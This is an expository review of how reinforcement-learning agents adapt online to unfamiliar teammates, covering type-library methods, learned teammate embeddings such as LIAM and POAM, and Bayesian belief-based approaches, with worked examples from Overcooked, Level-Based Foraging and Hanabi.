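# Learned teammate representations for adapting online to unfamiliar collaborators in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

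## The problem of working with an unfamiliar teammate

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Most of this work trains all the teammates together, so they can settle on whatever division of labour earns the most reward. But once an agent is in use, it may have to work with a person or another manufacturer's robot, whose behaviour its designers could neither choose nor study in advance. Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines as cooperation with new teammates on the fly, without an agreed protocol or joint training.

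The designers control one agent, called the ego agent, and everyone else on the team is a teammate. One way to help the ego agent work with an unfamiliar teammate is to give it a teammate embedding, a short vector that summarises how the teammate behaves. A neural network computes this vector from the interaction so far. The ego agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) takes the vector as an input, which allows online adaptation: the agent's behaviour can change during a game even though the network's weights usually stay fixed. Researchers disagree about how much the embedding contributes. Some hold that ordinary memory, trained on reward alone, serves the same purpose, and others that the outcome depends mostly on how varied the training partners were.

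### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

The standard way to train a team is self-play, in which one learning algorithm controls all the players and improves them together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers, without consulting each other, and score a point if they pull the same one. A pair trained by self-play might settle on the fourth lever and score every time, while a pair from a separate training run might settle on the seventh. A player from the first pair would then never score with a player from the second, even though the two levers are equally good. Each pair has adopted a convention, an arbitrary but consistent way of dividing or signalling work that partners must share to succeed.

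Hu and colleagues then cut the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Their self-play agents still chose levers worth 1.0, which earned them the full payoff with their training partners but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Two strangers who pick at random among those nine levers can expect only 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Other-Play, finds this solution by shuffling the labels of interchangeable states and actions separately for each player during training, so that conventions built on those labels no longer earn reward.

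Other-Play produces a fixed policy, though, that relies on the partner having reasoned the same way. If the game repeats and the stranger always pulls lever four, the Other-Play agent scores nothing in any round, while an agent that watches the first round can match the stranger from the second round on. Research on ad hoc teamwork mostly focuses on this kind of learning during the interaction.

Self-play has nevertheless done very well in games such as Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest that competition hides the problem, because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent in a two-player contest. In their small competitive example, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative example, it plans for 8, but the human's error leaves both players with 1.

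### The formal problem

Write π for the ego agent's policy and μ for the policies of all its teammates taken together. At each step the ego agent has a history: what it has observed, done and received as reward so far. The policy π turns that history into probabilities over the next action. With one particular set of teammates, the expected return is

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\mu\Big]$$

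where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Self-play is free to choose both π and μ. In ad hoc teamwork the teammates come from some population D, and the designer chooses only π:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim D}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

A common test procedure follows the formula closely. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a task and a team at random, replace one member with the ego agent, and average the team's score over many draws. The ego agent's training pool is the set of teammates it meets while learning, and held-out teammates are those reserved for testing.

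In the survey by Mirsky and colleagues, teammates in the population D must be able to contribute to the task and must share its goal, though they may have other preferences that do not conflict with it. The ego agent can influence what they do next but cannot rewrite their policies.

Nigam (2026) points out in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* that if the ego agent knew μ, and μ stayed fixed, the problem would reduce to an ordinary single-agent one, with the teammates' behaviour treated as part of the environment. The problem is harder here because the agent must use one policy for every μ in the population and can infer which one it faces only from the history.

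Partial observability leaves the ego agent with less evidence about its teammate. An environment is partially observable when an agent sees only part of the environment's state, such as the few squares around the agent. The ego agent may then miss what a teammate did and see only the result. Even when every player sees the whole board, the teammate's policy remains hidden.

Some teammates are easier to work with than others, so raw returns alone do not show how well the ego agent adapted. The best response to teammates μ is the policy that earns the highest team return with them. Normalised return divides the ego agent's return with a teammate by the best response's return with that teammate. Suppose a team scores 120 with a slow teammate, where the best possible is 150, and 180 with a fast one, where the best possible is 300. The raw score is higher with the fast teammate, but the normalised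 return is 0.8 with the slow teammate and 0.6 with the fast one, so the ego agent adapted better to the slow teammate. In practice, researchers have to estimate the best response, typically by training an agent with that one teammate, and any error in the estimate carries over into the normalised return.

### Three test games

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to make coordination hard. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The kitchen layouts pose different coordination problems. In one, the cooks keep blocking each other. In another, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In a third, the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

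*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the game as fully observable, so a player lacks only knowledge of the partner's plans. Carroll and colleagues give an example of the problem this causes. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, evidently about to pick up a plate. An agent that expects optimal play assumes the person will turn round and fetch an onion, so it keeps walking towards its own supply of plates and both players end up doing the same job.

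Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves over 400 time steps but drastically worse with a network trained to imitate human players. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since a clumsy partner limits what any team can earn. To measure the avoidable part, they trained another agent directly with the imitation network, which amounts to estimating a best response to it. This agent and its partner earned less than pairs of self-play agents, but far more than a self-play agent paired with the imitation network. Most self-play agents in that comparison struggled even to match an agent that simply imitated human play.

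Level-Based Foraging is a more abstract game about choosing when to help. Agents move around a grid of scattered food items, and every agent and item has a numerical level. Agents next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). A level 1 agent and a level 2 agent must therefore work together to collect a level 3 item, and an ego agent that misjudges where its teammate is heading will wait beside the wrong item. Experimenters can restrict each agent's view to a window or require every agent to take part in every collection. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes a version in which each agent's reward depends on its own contribution, and all agents' rewards add up to one when the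 team clears the grid. The reward in this version is not strictly shared, but the team's total still measures success.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who try to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend one of a limited supply of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The tokens are too few to identify every useful card, so good players use conventions that give hints extra meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) examined agents from separate training runs and found that one used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to indicate which card to play.

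Bard and colleagues then paired ten such agents, and one trained by a different algorithm, in every combination for the two-player game. The agents all scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply when they played with each other, and some scored essentially zero with every partner but themselves. Bard and colleagues also tried to add SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, but it crashed because its partners made moves that its code assumed nobody would make.

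These agents had no means of learning about a new partner, so the scores measure how incompatible their conventions were, not how hard it is to adapt. Separate training runs can also produce similar conventions. Agents trained with the other algorithm, Rainbow, reached nearly the same strategy in every run. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because the agents' very short memory limited them to a few possible conventions.

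### Libraries of types

Before researchers turned to embeddings, the usual approach was to prepare a list of hypotheses about how a teammate might behave. Each hypothesis is a type. Mirsky and colleagues record types written by hand, types learned as decision trees, and types taken from programs that students submitted for an assignment. The ego agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each type, and revises it with Bayes' rule as it watches:

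$$b_{t+1}(k)\;\propto\; b_t(k)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, k)$$

Here $b_t(k)$ is the current belief that the teammate is of type k, and the last factor is the probability that a teammate of type k would take the observed action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The ego agent also stores a response to each type and uses its belief to choose among them.

A well-known example is PLASTIC-Policy, which *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced for simulated robot soccer. The ego agent first plays 100,000 short attacks on goal with each of seven teams that other developers wrote: six entrants in the 2013 RoboCup competition, and agent2d, a published base team that many entrants build on. From each team's data, it learns a policy for playing with that team and records which situations followed which. When it joins a new team, it finds the situation in each of the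 seven records that is most like the current one, and compares what followed that situation with what happens next in the current game. A close match raises the probability it assigns to that old team. It then follows the policy for the most probable team.

Barrett and Stone replaced Bayes' rule with a gentler update because, under the exact rule, one bad prediction can reduce the probability of the right team to zero. Their version multiplies the belief in each team model by $1-\eta(1-P)$, where P is the probability that model gave to what happened and η is 0.1. One observation can therefore cut a belief by at most a tenth before the update rescales the beliefs to add up to one.

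Within 25 attacks, PLASTIC-Policy scored about as often as an agent that knew in advance which team it had joined. It beat both a single policy trained on pooled data from all seven teams and a trial-and-error method that rated the seven policies only by whether each attack ended in a goal. That method got one noisy signal per attack, while PLASTIC-Policy learned from every action. But all seven test teams were in the library, so the result shows that the agent can recognise a team it has played with before, which is easier than adapting to a held-out one.

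Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested held-out teammates in a pursuit game where four predators surround a prey. They scored the ego agent's advance knowledge of its teammates on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction of their actions and 0 means no better than assuming that all actions are equally likely. With a library built from 29 student-written predators, the score was 0.301. Leaving the current teammate's own type out of the library lowered it only to 0.280. A library can therefore help predict new teammates when they resemble old ones, as programs written for the same class assignment may well do. In *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, Neves and Sardinha (2022) write that PLASTIC-Policy works only if the current team is similar to one in its library.

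Some recent methods still use type libraries. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to see the teammates' actions or the full state, but its method required an explicit probability model of every team and task, which is practical only for small problems. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) replaces those models with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network learns from recorded games to estimate the probability of each team and task from the ego agent's own actions and partial observations. The ego agent then mixes its stored policies in proportion to these probabilities.

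On a 7×7 foraging grid, where the agent joined one of several known teams without being told which, one version of RecBayes finished in 8.9 steps on average, against 8.6 for the team's original member and 86 for a random player. It did less well on a 10×10 grid where it had to work out the task, taking 66.5 steps against 9.3 for the original member and 412 for a random player. An agent trained for the task and told of it in advance took 33.7. The published scale sets the random player at 0 and the original member at 1, so 66.5 steps scores 0.86 even though the team took about seven times as long as it did with its original member. A comparison with a best response would be much stricter.

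### When the teammate is not on the list

A type library can mislead the ego agent when the teammate fits none of its types. Suppose that the ego agent in Overcooked knows two types of cook. On each trip, type A fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.2, and each fetches a plate otherwise. The ego agent starts with even odds. An onion trip is four times as likely under A as under B, so after two onion trips the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of A, and the agent's belief in A is 16/17, or about 0.94. Such a fast update is sensible only if the teammate really is one of the two types.

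Now let the teammate fetch onions 60% of the time, which fits neither type. It is easiest to follow the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the belief in A divided by the belief in B. Each onion trip adds ln 4, about 1.39, and each plate trip subtracts the same amount. The average change per trip is

$$0.6\times 1.39-0.4\times 1.39\approx 0.28$$

After 20 trips the expected log-odds are about 5.5, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1, or more than 99% confidence that the teammate is type A. The belief drifts toward type A because 0.6 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, and the rule assigns probability only to types A and B. Further evidence only makes the ego agent more certain of something false. The false belief can also differ between runs. In about 13% of them, the teammate fetches fewer than ten onions in the 20 trips, and the ego agent ends up at least 94% confident in type B.

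The ego agent then plays its stored response to type A, which presumably leaves the onions to the teammate and focuses on plates. But the teammate also goes for a plate on four trips in ten, and the library has no response suited to a cook who splits the work 60 to 40.

PLASTIC-Policy's gentler update slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. With η at 0.1, two onion trips raise the belief in A only to 0.53, and the expected log-odds take about 360 trips to reach 99% confidence, compared with 17 under the exact rule. But PLASTIC-Policy follows the most probable policy, so a belief of 0.53 already makes it treat the teammate as type A.

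Learned embeddings are meant to relax the assumptions behind this failure and two related ones. The most obvious assumption is that the list of teammate types is known in advance. An embedding is a point in a continuous space, so in principle a 60% cook can fall between the 80% cook and the 20% cook, provided the policy has learned in training how to act there.

Some methods also assume that the ego agent can fully observe its teammates. Barrett and Stone, for example, gave their ego agent the exact position and velocity of every player. RecBayes does not need this information, but it still assumes that the teammates come from a closed list.

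The last assumption is that behaviour stays fixed for the whole episode. If a type A cook works for 20 trips and then switches to type B, the exact update needs roughly another 20 trips to return to even odds. Some type-based methods let the belief decay towards its starting point so that it can recover sooner, as Mirsky and colleagues note, but type-based methods usually assume that a teammate's type never changes.

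## Embeddings trained to predict what the teammate sees and does

Reward alone gives the ego agent little information about how its teammate behaves. In Level-Based Foraging, dozens of steps can pass before anyone collects any food, and a low return does not show whether the ego agent misjudged its teammate or took a bad route. A record of what the teammate saw and did is much more informative because it gives the learning algorithm something to check its predictions against at every step. Designers who train in simulation can usually get this record because they run the teammates' programs themselves.

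Explicit modelling trains part of the agent to represent the teammate instead of relying on general memory. The main argument for it is that a network that can predict what the teammate sees and does from the ego agent's limited view must have captured something about the teammate's habits, and perhaps about parts of the environment that the ego agent cannot see. The agent needs the teammate's data only during training, so it can later work with an unfamiliar teammate whose observations it cannot access.

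### How LIAM works

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) turned this argument into a method called Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). Throughout each training episode, the ego agent's teammate follows a single policy drawn at random from a fixed set. The ego agent is never told which policy the teammate is using.

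LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network that reads only the ego agent's own observations $o$ and actions $a$. At step t it produces the embedding

$$z_t=f(o_{1:t},\,a_{1:t-1})$$

The encoder's memory starts afresh in each episode, so any evidence about the current teammate has to come from the current interaction.

A second network, the decoder, takes $z_t$ and produces two outputs. One is an estimate of what the teammate observes at step t. The other is a probability for each action that the teammate might take at that step. The ego agent has not yet seen the effect of that action, so the decoder cannot simply copy the answer from the encoder's input. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

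$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert g_o(z_t)-\tilde o_t\rVert^{2}-\log g_a(\tilde a_t\mid z_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ and $\tilde a_t$ are the teammate's actual observation and action, $g_o$ and $g_a$ are the decoder's two outputs, and H is the length of the episode. The first term is the squared error of the estimated observation. The second penalises the decoder for giving a low probability to the action the teammate took. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

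Training with squared error also favours hedged predictions until the interaction provides some evidence. In one of the test games, the teammate can see the ego agent's colour but the ego agent cannot. The teammate's observation encodes the colour as three numbers, with 1 for the true colour and 0 for the other two. If all three colours are equally likely, a decoder that predicts a single colour has an error of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 4/3 on average. A decoder that outputs 1/3 for each colour always has an error of 2/3.

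The ego agent's policy takes $z_t$ as an input along with the current observation. Papoudakis and colleagues trained the policy with A2C, a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates future reward and the policy shifts towards actions that do better than the estimate. They blocked the gradients from this reward training (the corrections that pass backwards through a network) from reaching the encoder, so the encoder learns only from prediction errors. After training, the ego agent needs the encoder and policy but not the decoder.

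With the reward gradients blocked, nothing in the encoder's training indicates which numbers in the teammate's observation matter for the ego agent's decisions. The squared error counts them all equally, so the embedding can use much of its limited capacity on irrelevant detail. Papoudakis and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem with camera images, where most pixels have no bearing on the teammate's behaviour. They tested LIAM only on observations that were short lists of numbers.

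### Comparisons with familiar teammates

The experiments used three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. Only double speaker-listener was fully cooperative. In this game, two agents must each reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but each can see only its partner's colour. They send each other messages, and the ten teammate policies include different codes for the colours.

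The second game was Level-Based Foraging on a 20×20 grid, in the version where each agent earns reward for its own contribution. The ego agent saw four cells in each direction, while its teammate saw the whole grid. Four of the teammate policies were hand-written rules, such as heading for the closest food, and six came from reinforcement learning. In the third game, three predators chased the ego agent, so the agents it modelled were opponents.

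Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with five other agents, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Agent | What trains its representation of the other agents | What it reads during a game |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Prediction of their observations and actions | The ego agent's own observations and actions |
| FIAM (full information) | The same prediction | The other agents' actual observations and actions |
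| NAM (no agent model) | Reward alone, through a policy with recurrent memory | The ego agent's own observations and actions |
| VariBad | Prediction of the ego agent's own next observation and reward | The ego agent's own observations and actions |
| CBAM (classification) | Identification of the policy in use, from a list of ten | The ego agent's own observations and actions |
| CARL (contrastive learning) | Matching the ego agent's record of an episode with the other agents' record of it | The ego agent's own observations and actions |

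Over five runs with different random seeds, LIAM's average return was closer to FIAM's than to NAM's in all three games. The comparison with NAM is the most relevant to whether explicit modelling helps, because NAM has a memory and could in principle learn to represent the teammate from reward alone. But LIAM was also trained on the other agents' observations and actions, which NAM never received, so LIAM's advantage could come from this extra information rather than from having a separate teammate model. Later retests of LIAM have revisited this comparison.

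CARL helps separate the two explanations because its training used the same extra data as LIAM's. CARL has one encoder for the ego agent's record and another for the teammate's. Training pulls the two embeddings together if the records come from the same episode and pushes them apart otherwise. CARL still earned lower returns than LIAM. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that the matching task was too easy. If both agents can see the teammate's position, that alone may be enough to match the records, and the embedding need not capture anything else. So access to the teammate's data did not guarantee a good embedding, and the choice of training task mattered too.

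Much like the type libraries, CBAM uses a classifier to identify the teammate from a fixed list. Its returns were close to LIAM's in the speaker-listener game, because the teammates' message codes were clearly distinct. In the other two games, the classifier could not distinguish the policies, and CBAM's returns fell further behind LIAM's.

Papoudakis and colleagues then increased the number of teammate policies in the speaker-listener game from ten to 100 by pairing every message code with every way of navigating. LIAM's lead over CBAM grew considerably. A classifier like CBAM has to treat each combination as a separate label, while an embedding can represent the code and the movement separately. The ego agent trained with all 100 combinations, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIAM could handle a familiar code paired with a way of moving it hadn't seen with that code.

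In all these experiments, the ego agent played only with policies from its training pool. The results show that LIAM can handle familiar teammates from a partial view without being told which one is present, but they do not test it with unfamiliar teammates. FIAM learns a single policy for all ten teammates rather than a best response to each, so the gap between LIAM and FIAM does not show how much return a policy specialized for each teammate could have achieved.

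### What the embedding captures

In one episode of the speaker-listener game, the embedding changed as evidence came in. The ego agent was red and its teammate blue. At the start, the decoder's three values for the ego agent's colour were all close to 0.3, as expected with a squared-error loss. By step 7 the value for blue was highest, and the ego agent started moving towards the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the teammate reacted. After step 10 the estimate changed to red, and the ego agent turned towards the correct landmark.

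The teammate's reactions presumably helped because they revealed its code. The ego agent could see that its teammate was blue, so it could learn what a message meant to the teammate by watching where the teammate went next. Across many episodes, the decoder identified both the teammate's action and the ego agent's colour with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps. It predicted actions less accurately in foraging and predator-prey, where the other agents were often out of sight.

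Papoudakis and colleagues also removed or changed parts of LIAM in the speaker-listener game, in six variants:

- Two variants predicted only the teammate's actions or only its observations. Both earned significantly less than the full method.
- Two variants left either the ego agent's actions or its observations out of the encoder's input, and these also did significantly worse. Messages count as actions in this game, so an encoder that does not receive them cannot connect the teammate's reactions to what the ego agent sent.
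- One variant predicted the ego agent's own next observation and its own action instead of the teammate's data. It had the lowest return of all.
- The last variant produced a probability distribution over embeddings, broadly the approach that MeLIBA, another teammate-modelling method, uses to represent uncertainty. It did worse than plain LIAM, and Papoudakis and colleagues blame a training penalty that made the embeddings less informative.

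These results support predicting both what the teammate sees and what it does, at least in this game. They also suggest that the embedding describes more than the teammate. The ego agent can't see its own colour, which is part of the environment's state, but LIAM learns to infer it because the teammate can see it. In foraging, the teammate's observation also includes food beyond the ego agent's view. Some of LIAM's advantage may therefore come from inferring the state of the game more accurately rather than from modelling the teammate's behaviour better.

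A plot of the embeddings at step 20 is consistent with this. Embeddings from episodes with the same teammate policy tended to lie close together, but each policy appeared in several separate clusters. Papoudakis and colleagues speculate that the clusters reflect other features of the episode, such as the ego agent's colour and the message it received.

LIAM also depends on the teammate's actions affecting what the ego agent observes. If they don't, the encoder's input contains no information about the teammate, and the encoder can learn only an average over the teammates in the training pool. More training would not supply the missing information. For example, a kitchen robot could not learn a cook's habits if the cook worked behind a wall and the food never reached the robot's side.

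### From one controlled agent to several

LIAM controls a single agent, but a company might have several robots in a warehouse alongside another company's machines. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, in which the designers control N members of a team of M, and N can change from one episode to the next. The paper's method, POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling), gives each controlled agent an embedding computed from its own observations and actions. During training, a decoder predicts the observations and actions of all its teammates, including the other controlled agents. The controlled agents share one set of network weights, with an identity number as an extra input so that they can take different roles.

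POAM also uses the uncontrolled teammates' experience to train its critic. These teammates are already competent when training begins, so their experience gives the critic examples of good play early on. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' actions, because its learning algorithm is sensitive to data from other policies.

A small game shows why copying one ad hoc agent several times can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled agent that joins two of them wins with probability 4/9 whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to learn any particular strategy. If two copies of it join one uncontrolled agent, and both copies choose 1 with the same probability, the team still wins with probability at most 4/9. But if one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other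 always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

Wang and colleagues ran this game for 25 turns with 3 points per win, so the expected score for two well-coordinated agents was 50. POAM averaged 48.9. Two copies of an agent trained alone averaged 22.5. That agent was trained with a version of POAM that Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent to LIAM. The uncontrolled agent's behaviour never varies in this game, so the result shows the value of training the controlled agents together rather than the value of the embedding.

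The larger experiments used a cooperative predator-prey task and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. The training pool for each task contained five teams, each trained with a different multi-agent learning algorithm. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained IPPO-NAHT, which is POAM without the teammate model but with the recurrent memory and the critic's extra data.

With teammates from the training pool, POAM reached higher final returns than IPPO-NAHT in three of the five tasks. In the other two, with eight and ten soldiers on the team, POAM learned faster but both methods reached about the same final return. Wang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because POAM computes its embedding from observations that the memory-based agent also has. The embedding therefore adds no information during a game and can only help the agent learn to use what it already observes.

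The copied single agent had very uneven results. In a battle of three soldiers against five, it averaged 19.1 out of 20 with teams from the five algorithms, while the best self-play team averaged 13.8 with teams from other algorithms. In the ten-soldier battle, it averaged 15.9 and the best self-play team averaged 18.3. Its returns fell as the number of copies rose, but with only one controlled agent it performed about as well as POAM.

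### POAM's test with unseen teammates

Unlike the LIAM experiments, the POAM experiments included held-out teammates. Wang and colleagues reran the five learning algorithms with new random seeds, which tends to produce teams with different conventions, and paired the resulting teams with agents that had not trained with them. Both POAM and IPPO-NAHT achieved lower returns with these teams than with the training teams. POAM's return was significantly higher than IPPO-NAHT's in three of the five tasks: predator-prey, the five-against-six battle, and the three-against-five battle. Its advantage was smaller in the eight-soldier and ten-soldier battles.

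Those two battles may have required less adaptation. In the ten-soldier battle, self-play teams scored 18.9 to 19.9 with their own training partners and averaged 17.1 to 18.3 with teams from other algorithms. In the five-soldier battle, the corresponding ranges were 16.7 to 18.8 and 9.8 to 11.1. A teammate model can add little when unfamiliar teammates already work well together. The battle of three against five fits this explanation less well, since one algorithm produced teams that scored slightly better with other teams than with their own partners.

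In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained the controlled agents with teams from three of the algorithms and tested them with teams from the other two. POAM again generally did better than IPPO-NAHT. The two tests are good evidence that predicting teammates can help with teams outside the training pool. But the held-out teams were also trained by reinforcement learning on the same task with the same reward, so they probably resembled the training teams far more than a person would. Also, only POAM's training used the teammates' observations and actions as prediction targets, which gave it the same advantage over the memory-based IPPO-NAHT that LIAM had over NAM.

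A later paper, *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), suggests that a different architecture can do better without a separate teammate model. It uses a transformer, a network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, to choose actions for all the controlled agents together. In one StarCraft II task, the transformer earned more reward with unseen teams than a version of POAM that also pooled the controlled agents' observations, and it took less than half as many training steps to level off. It earned less reward without its record of past observations. The transformer may have learned to model its teammates through that history, but the experiment did not test this.

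### Predictions in newer kinds of policy

*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses teammate predictions to guide a different kind of policy. Chan, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises a single expected return, often settles on one dominant behaviour even when a task allows several good ways to cooperate. For instance, two cooks in Overcooked might do equally well by passing onions across the counter or by each making their own soup. An agent that has learned only one of these plans will struggle with a teammate who prefers the other.

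PADiff's policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until an action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so one policy can retain several ways of cooperating. The network that removes the noise also receives predictive information about the teammates, which steers it towards an action that suits them. Chan and colleagues report that PADiff significantly outperformed earlier methods in three environments. PADiff changes the form of the policy and also adds predictions, so this result alone does not show how much the predictions contributed.

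LIAM and POAM both learn by playing many games with their training teammates, which can be expensive or dangerous with physical robots. *DiTAC* (Wang, Gu and colleagues) instead trains the ego agent entirely from recorded games. During training, the program hides some agents' observations and actions at random, and a transformer learns to fill them in. At test time, it hides all the teammates' data, so the ego agent has to infer what they are doing from its own observations and actions.

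The transformer produces a vector for each agent and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which had 64 entries in the main experiments. DiTAC averages these entries into a single team embedding, and a second transformer uses this embedding and the ego agent's recent history to choose an action. The codebook resembles a library of types that the designers do not have to write. It is meant to make the agent more robust, because unfamiliar behaviour still maps to an entry that the policy was trained on. But as with a type library, a new teammate may not match any entry well.

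In tests with unseen teammates, DiTAC outperformed versions of LIAM and another embedding method adapted to recorded data. The adapted LIAM barely collected a single food item in Level-Based Foraging. This is weak evidence of how LIAM performs as designed, because it normally learns by interacting with its teammates. DiTAC's results were still modest. In five of the six settings, its average return with unseen teammates was below the average in the recorded games. In Level-Based Foraging it was 0.24, compared with 0.38 in the recordings.

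DiTAC also did about as well with a team embedding computed from one past time step as from five. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that longer segments of non-expert play add irrelevant noise. But one step provides very little evidence about a teammate's habits, so the embedding may mostly help the ego agent infer missing information about the current situation. Varying the codebook size from 32 to 256 entries also made little difference, which Wang, Gu and colleagues take to mean that these tasks involve only a few patterns of teamwork.

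## Beliefs that carry uncertainty about the teammate

LIAM gives the policy a single vector at each step, and its training doesn't require that vector to reflect how much evidence it is based on. Suppose the vector for a new cook in Overcooked falls halfway between an onion carrier's and a plate carrier's. The cook may really split the work evenly, or there may not yet be enough evidence to tell which kind of cook it is. In the first case, the ego agent should settle into a matching routine, but in the second it may do better to test the cook, even if that lowers the team's score.

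Some researchers argue that the policy should receive a belief about the teammate that includes uncertainty, instead of a single best guess. The ego agent can then weigh the benefits of learning more about the teammate against the drawbacks.

### When finding out is worth the cost

Suppose the teammate is equally likely to be either of two types. In each round, the ego agent can take a safe role, which earns the team 6 points and reveals nothing about the teammate. Or it can take a role that suits one of the types, which earns 10 points if the teammate is that type and 0 if not. Either result reveals the teammate's type.

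With one round left, committing earns 5 points on average, so the safe role, which earns 6, is better. With two rounds left, an agent that commits earns 5 on average in the first round, learns the teammate's type, and earns a certain 10 in the second by taking the matching role. It averages 15 in total, against 12 for playing safe twice. An agent that looks only one round ahead compares 5 with 6 every time, so it always plays safe and never learns which teammate it has. Over ten rounds it earns 60 points, instead of the 95 it would average by committing in the first round.

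An agent that acts on its best guess about the teammate's type makes the opposite mistake. It treats that guess as certain and commits to it even when only one round is left.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as how much more return an optimal agent can expect from its current situation with what it has learned than with its initial beliefs. In this example, knowing the type with one round left is worth 4 points, since the agent can earn 10 instead of 6. Committing one round earlier loses the agent 1 point on average, so finding out the type brings a net gain of 3. Information that cannot help the agent earn more has no value under this definition.

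Interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning extends this reasoning to whole games. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, developed it for agents with separate goals, but the same equation works with a shared reward. The policy acts on the state s together with a belief b over the policies the teammate might be following. The best achievable value is

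$$V(s,b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\tilde a}P(\tilde a\mid s,b)\Big[r(s,a,\tilde a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\tilde a)\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

Here $P(\tilde a\mid s,b)$ is the probability that the teammate takes action $\tilde a$, averaged over the belief, and $b'$ is the belief after a Bayes' rule update on that action. The ego agent's action $a$ affects the immediate reward and the states that follow, which in turn affect what the teammate's later behaviour can reveal. A policy that achieves this value is Bayes-optimal. It gathers information whenever that raises the expected return, without a separate rule for exploration.

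Solving the equation exactly is intractable for almost any interesting game, because it requires comparing plans that each specify what to do after every possible sequence of teammate actions. Even if each player has only two actions and the state never changes, there are 128 plans for three rounds and more than two billion for five. Hoang and Low's approximation keeps only the best plan for each of a sample of beliefs. An earlier method, by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier in 2003, looked only a short way ahead and added an estimate of the value of perfect information. Maintaining the belief can also be hard, though the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it is tractable under certain assumptions, such as that the other agents' strategies are independent of each other.

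A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only for its prior, the belief it starts with. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019) found that the prior can significantly affect long-term performance, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the prior gives a teammate's policy zero probability, as with the 60% cook and the two-type library, planning with the belief does not correct the error.

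### How MeLIBA learns a belief

In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) replaced the exact calculation with training. Under their method, MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), the agent plays many games with teammates drawn at random from the training pool. The objective is the total return in each game, including rewards received while the agent is still learning about its teammate. The training pool therefore serves as the prior, and a policy that fully maximized this objective would be Bayes-optimal for that pool.

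MeLIBA's belief covers two latents, which are hidden quantities that the network has to infer. The latent $m$ represents the teammate's character and stays the same throughout the game, while $m_t$ represents its mental state and can change. For example, if a teammate helps only after the ego agent has helped twice in a row, that rule is part of its character, and the number of times in a row the ego agent has just helped is part of its mental state.

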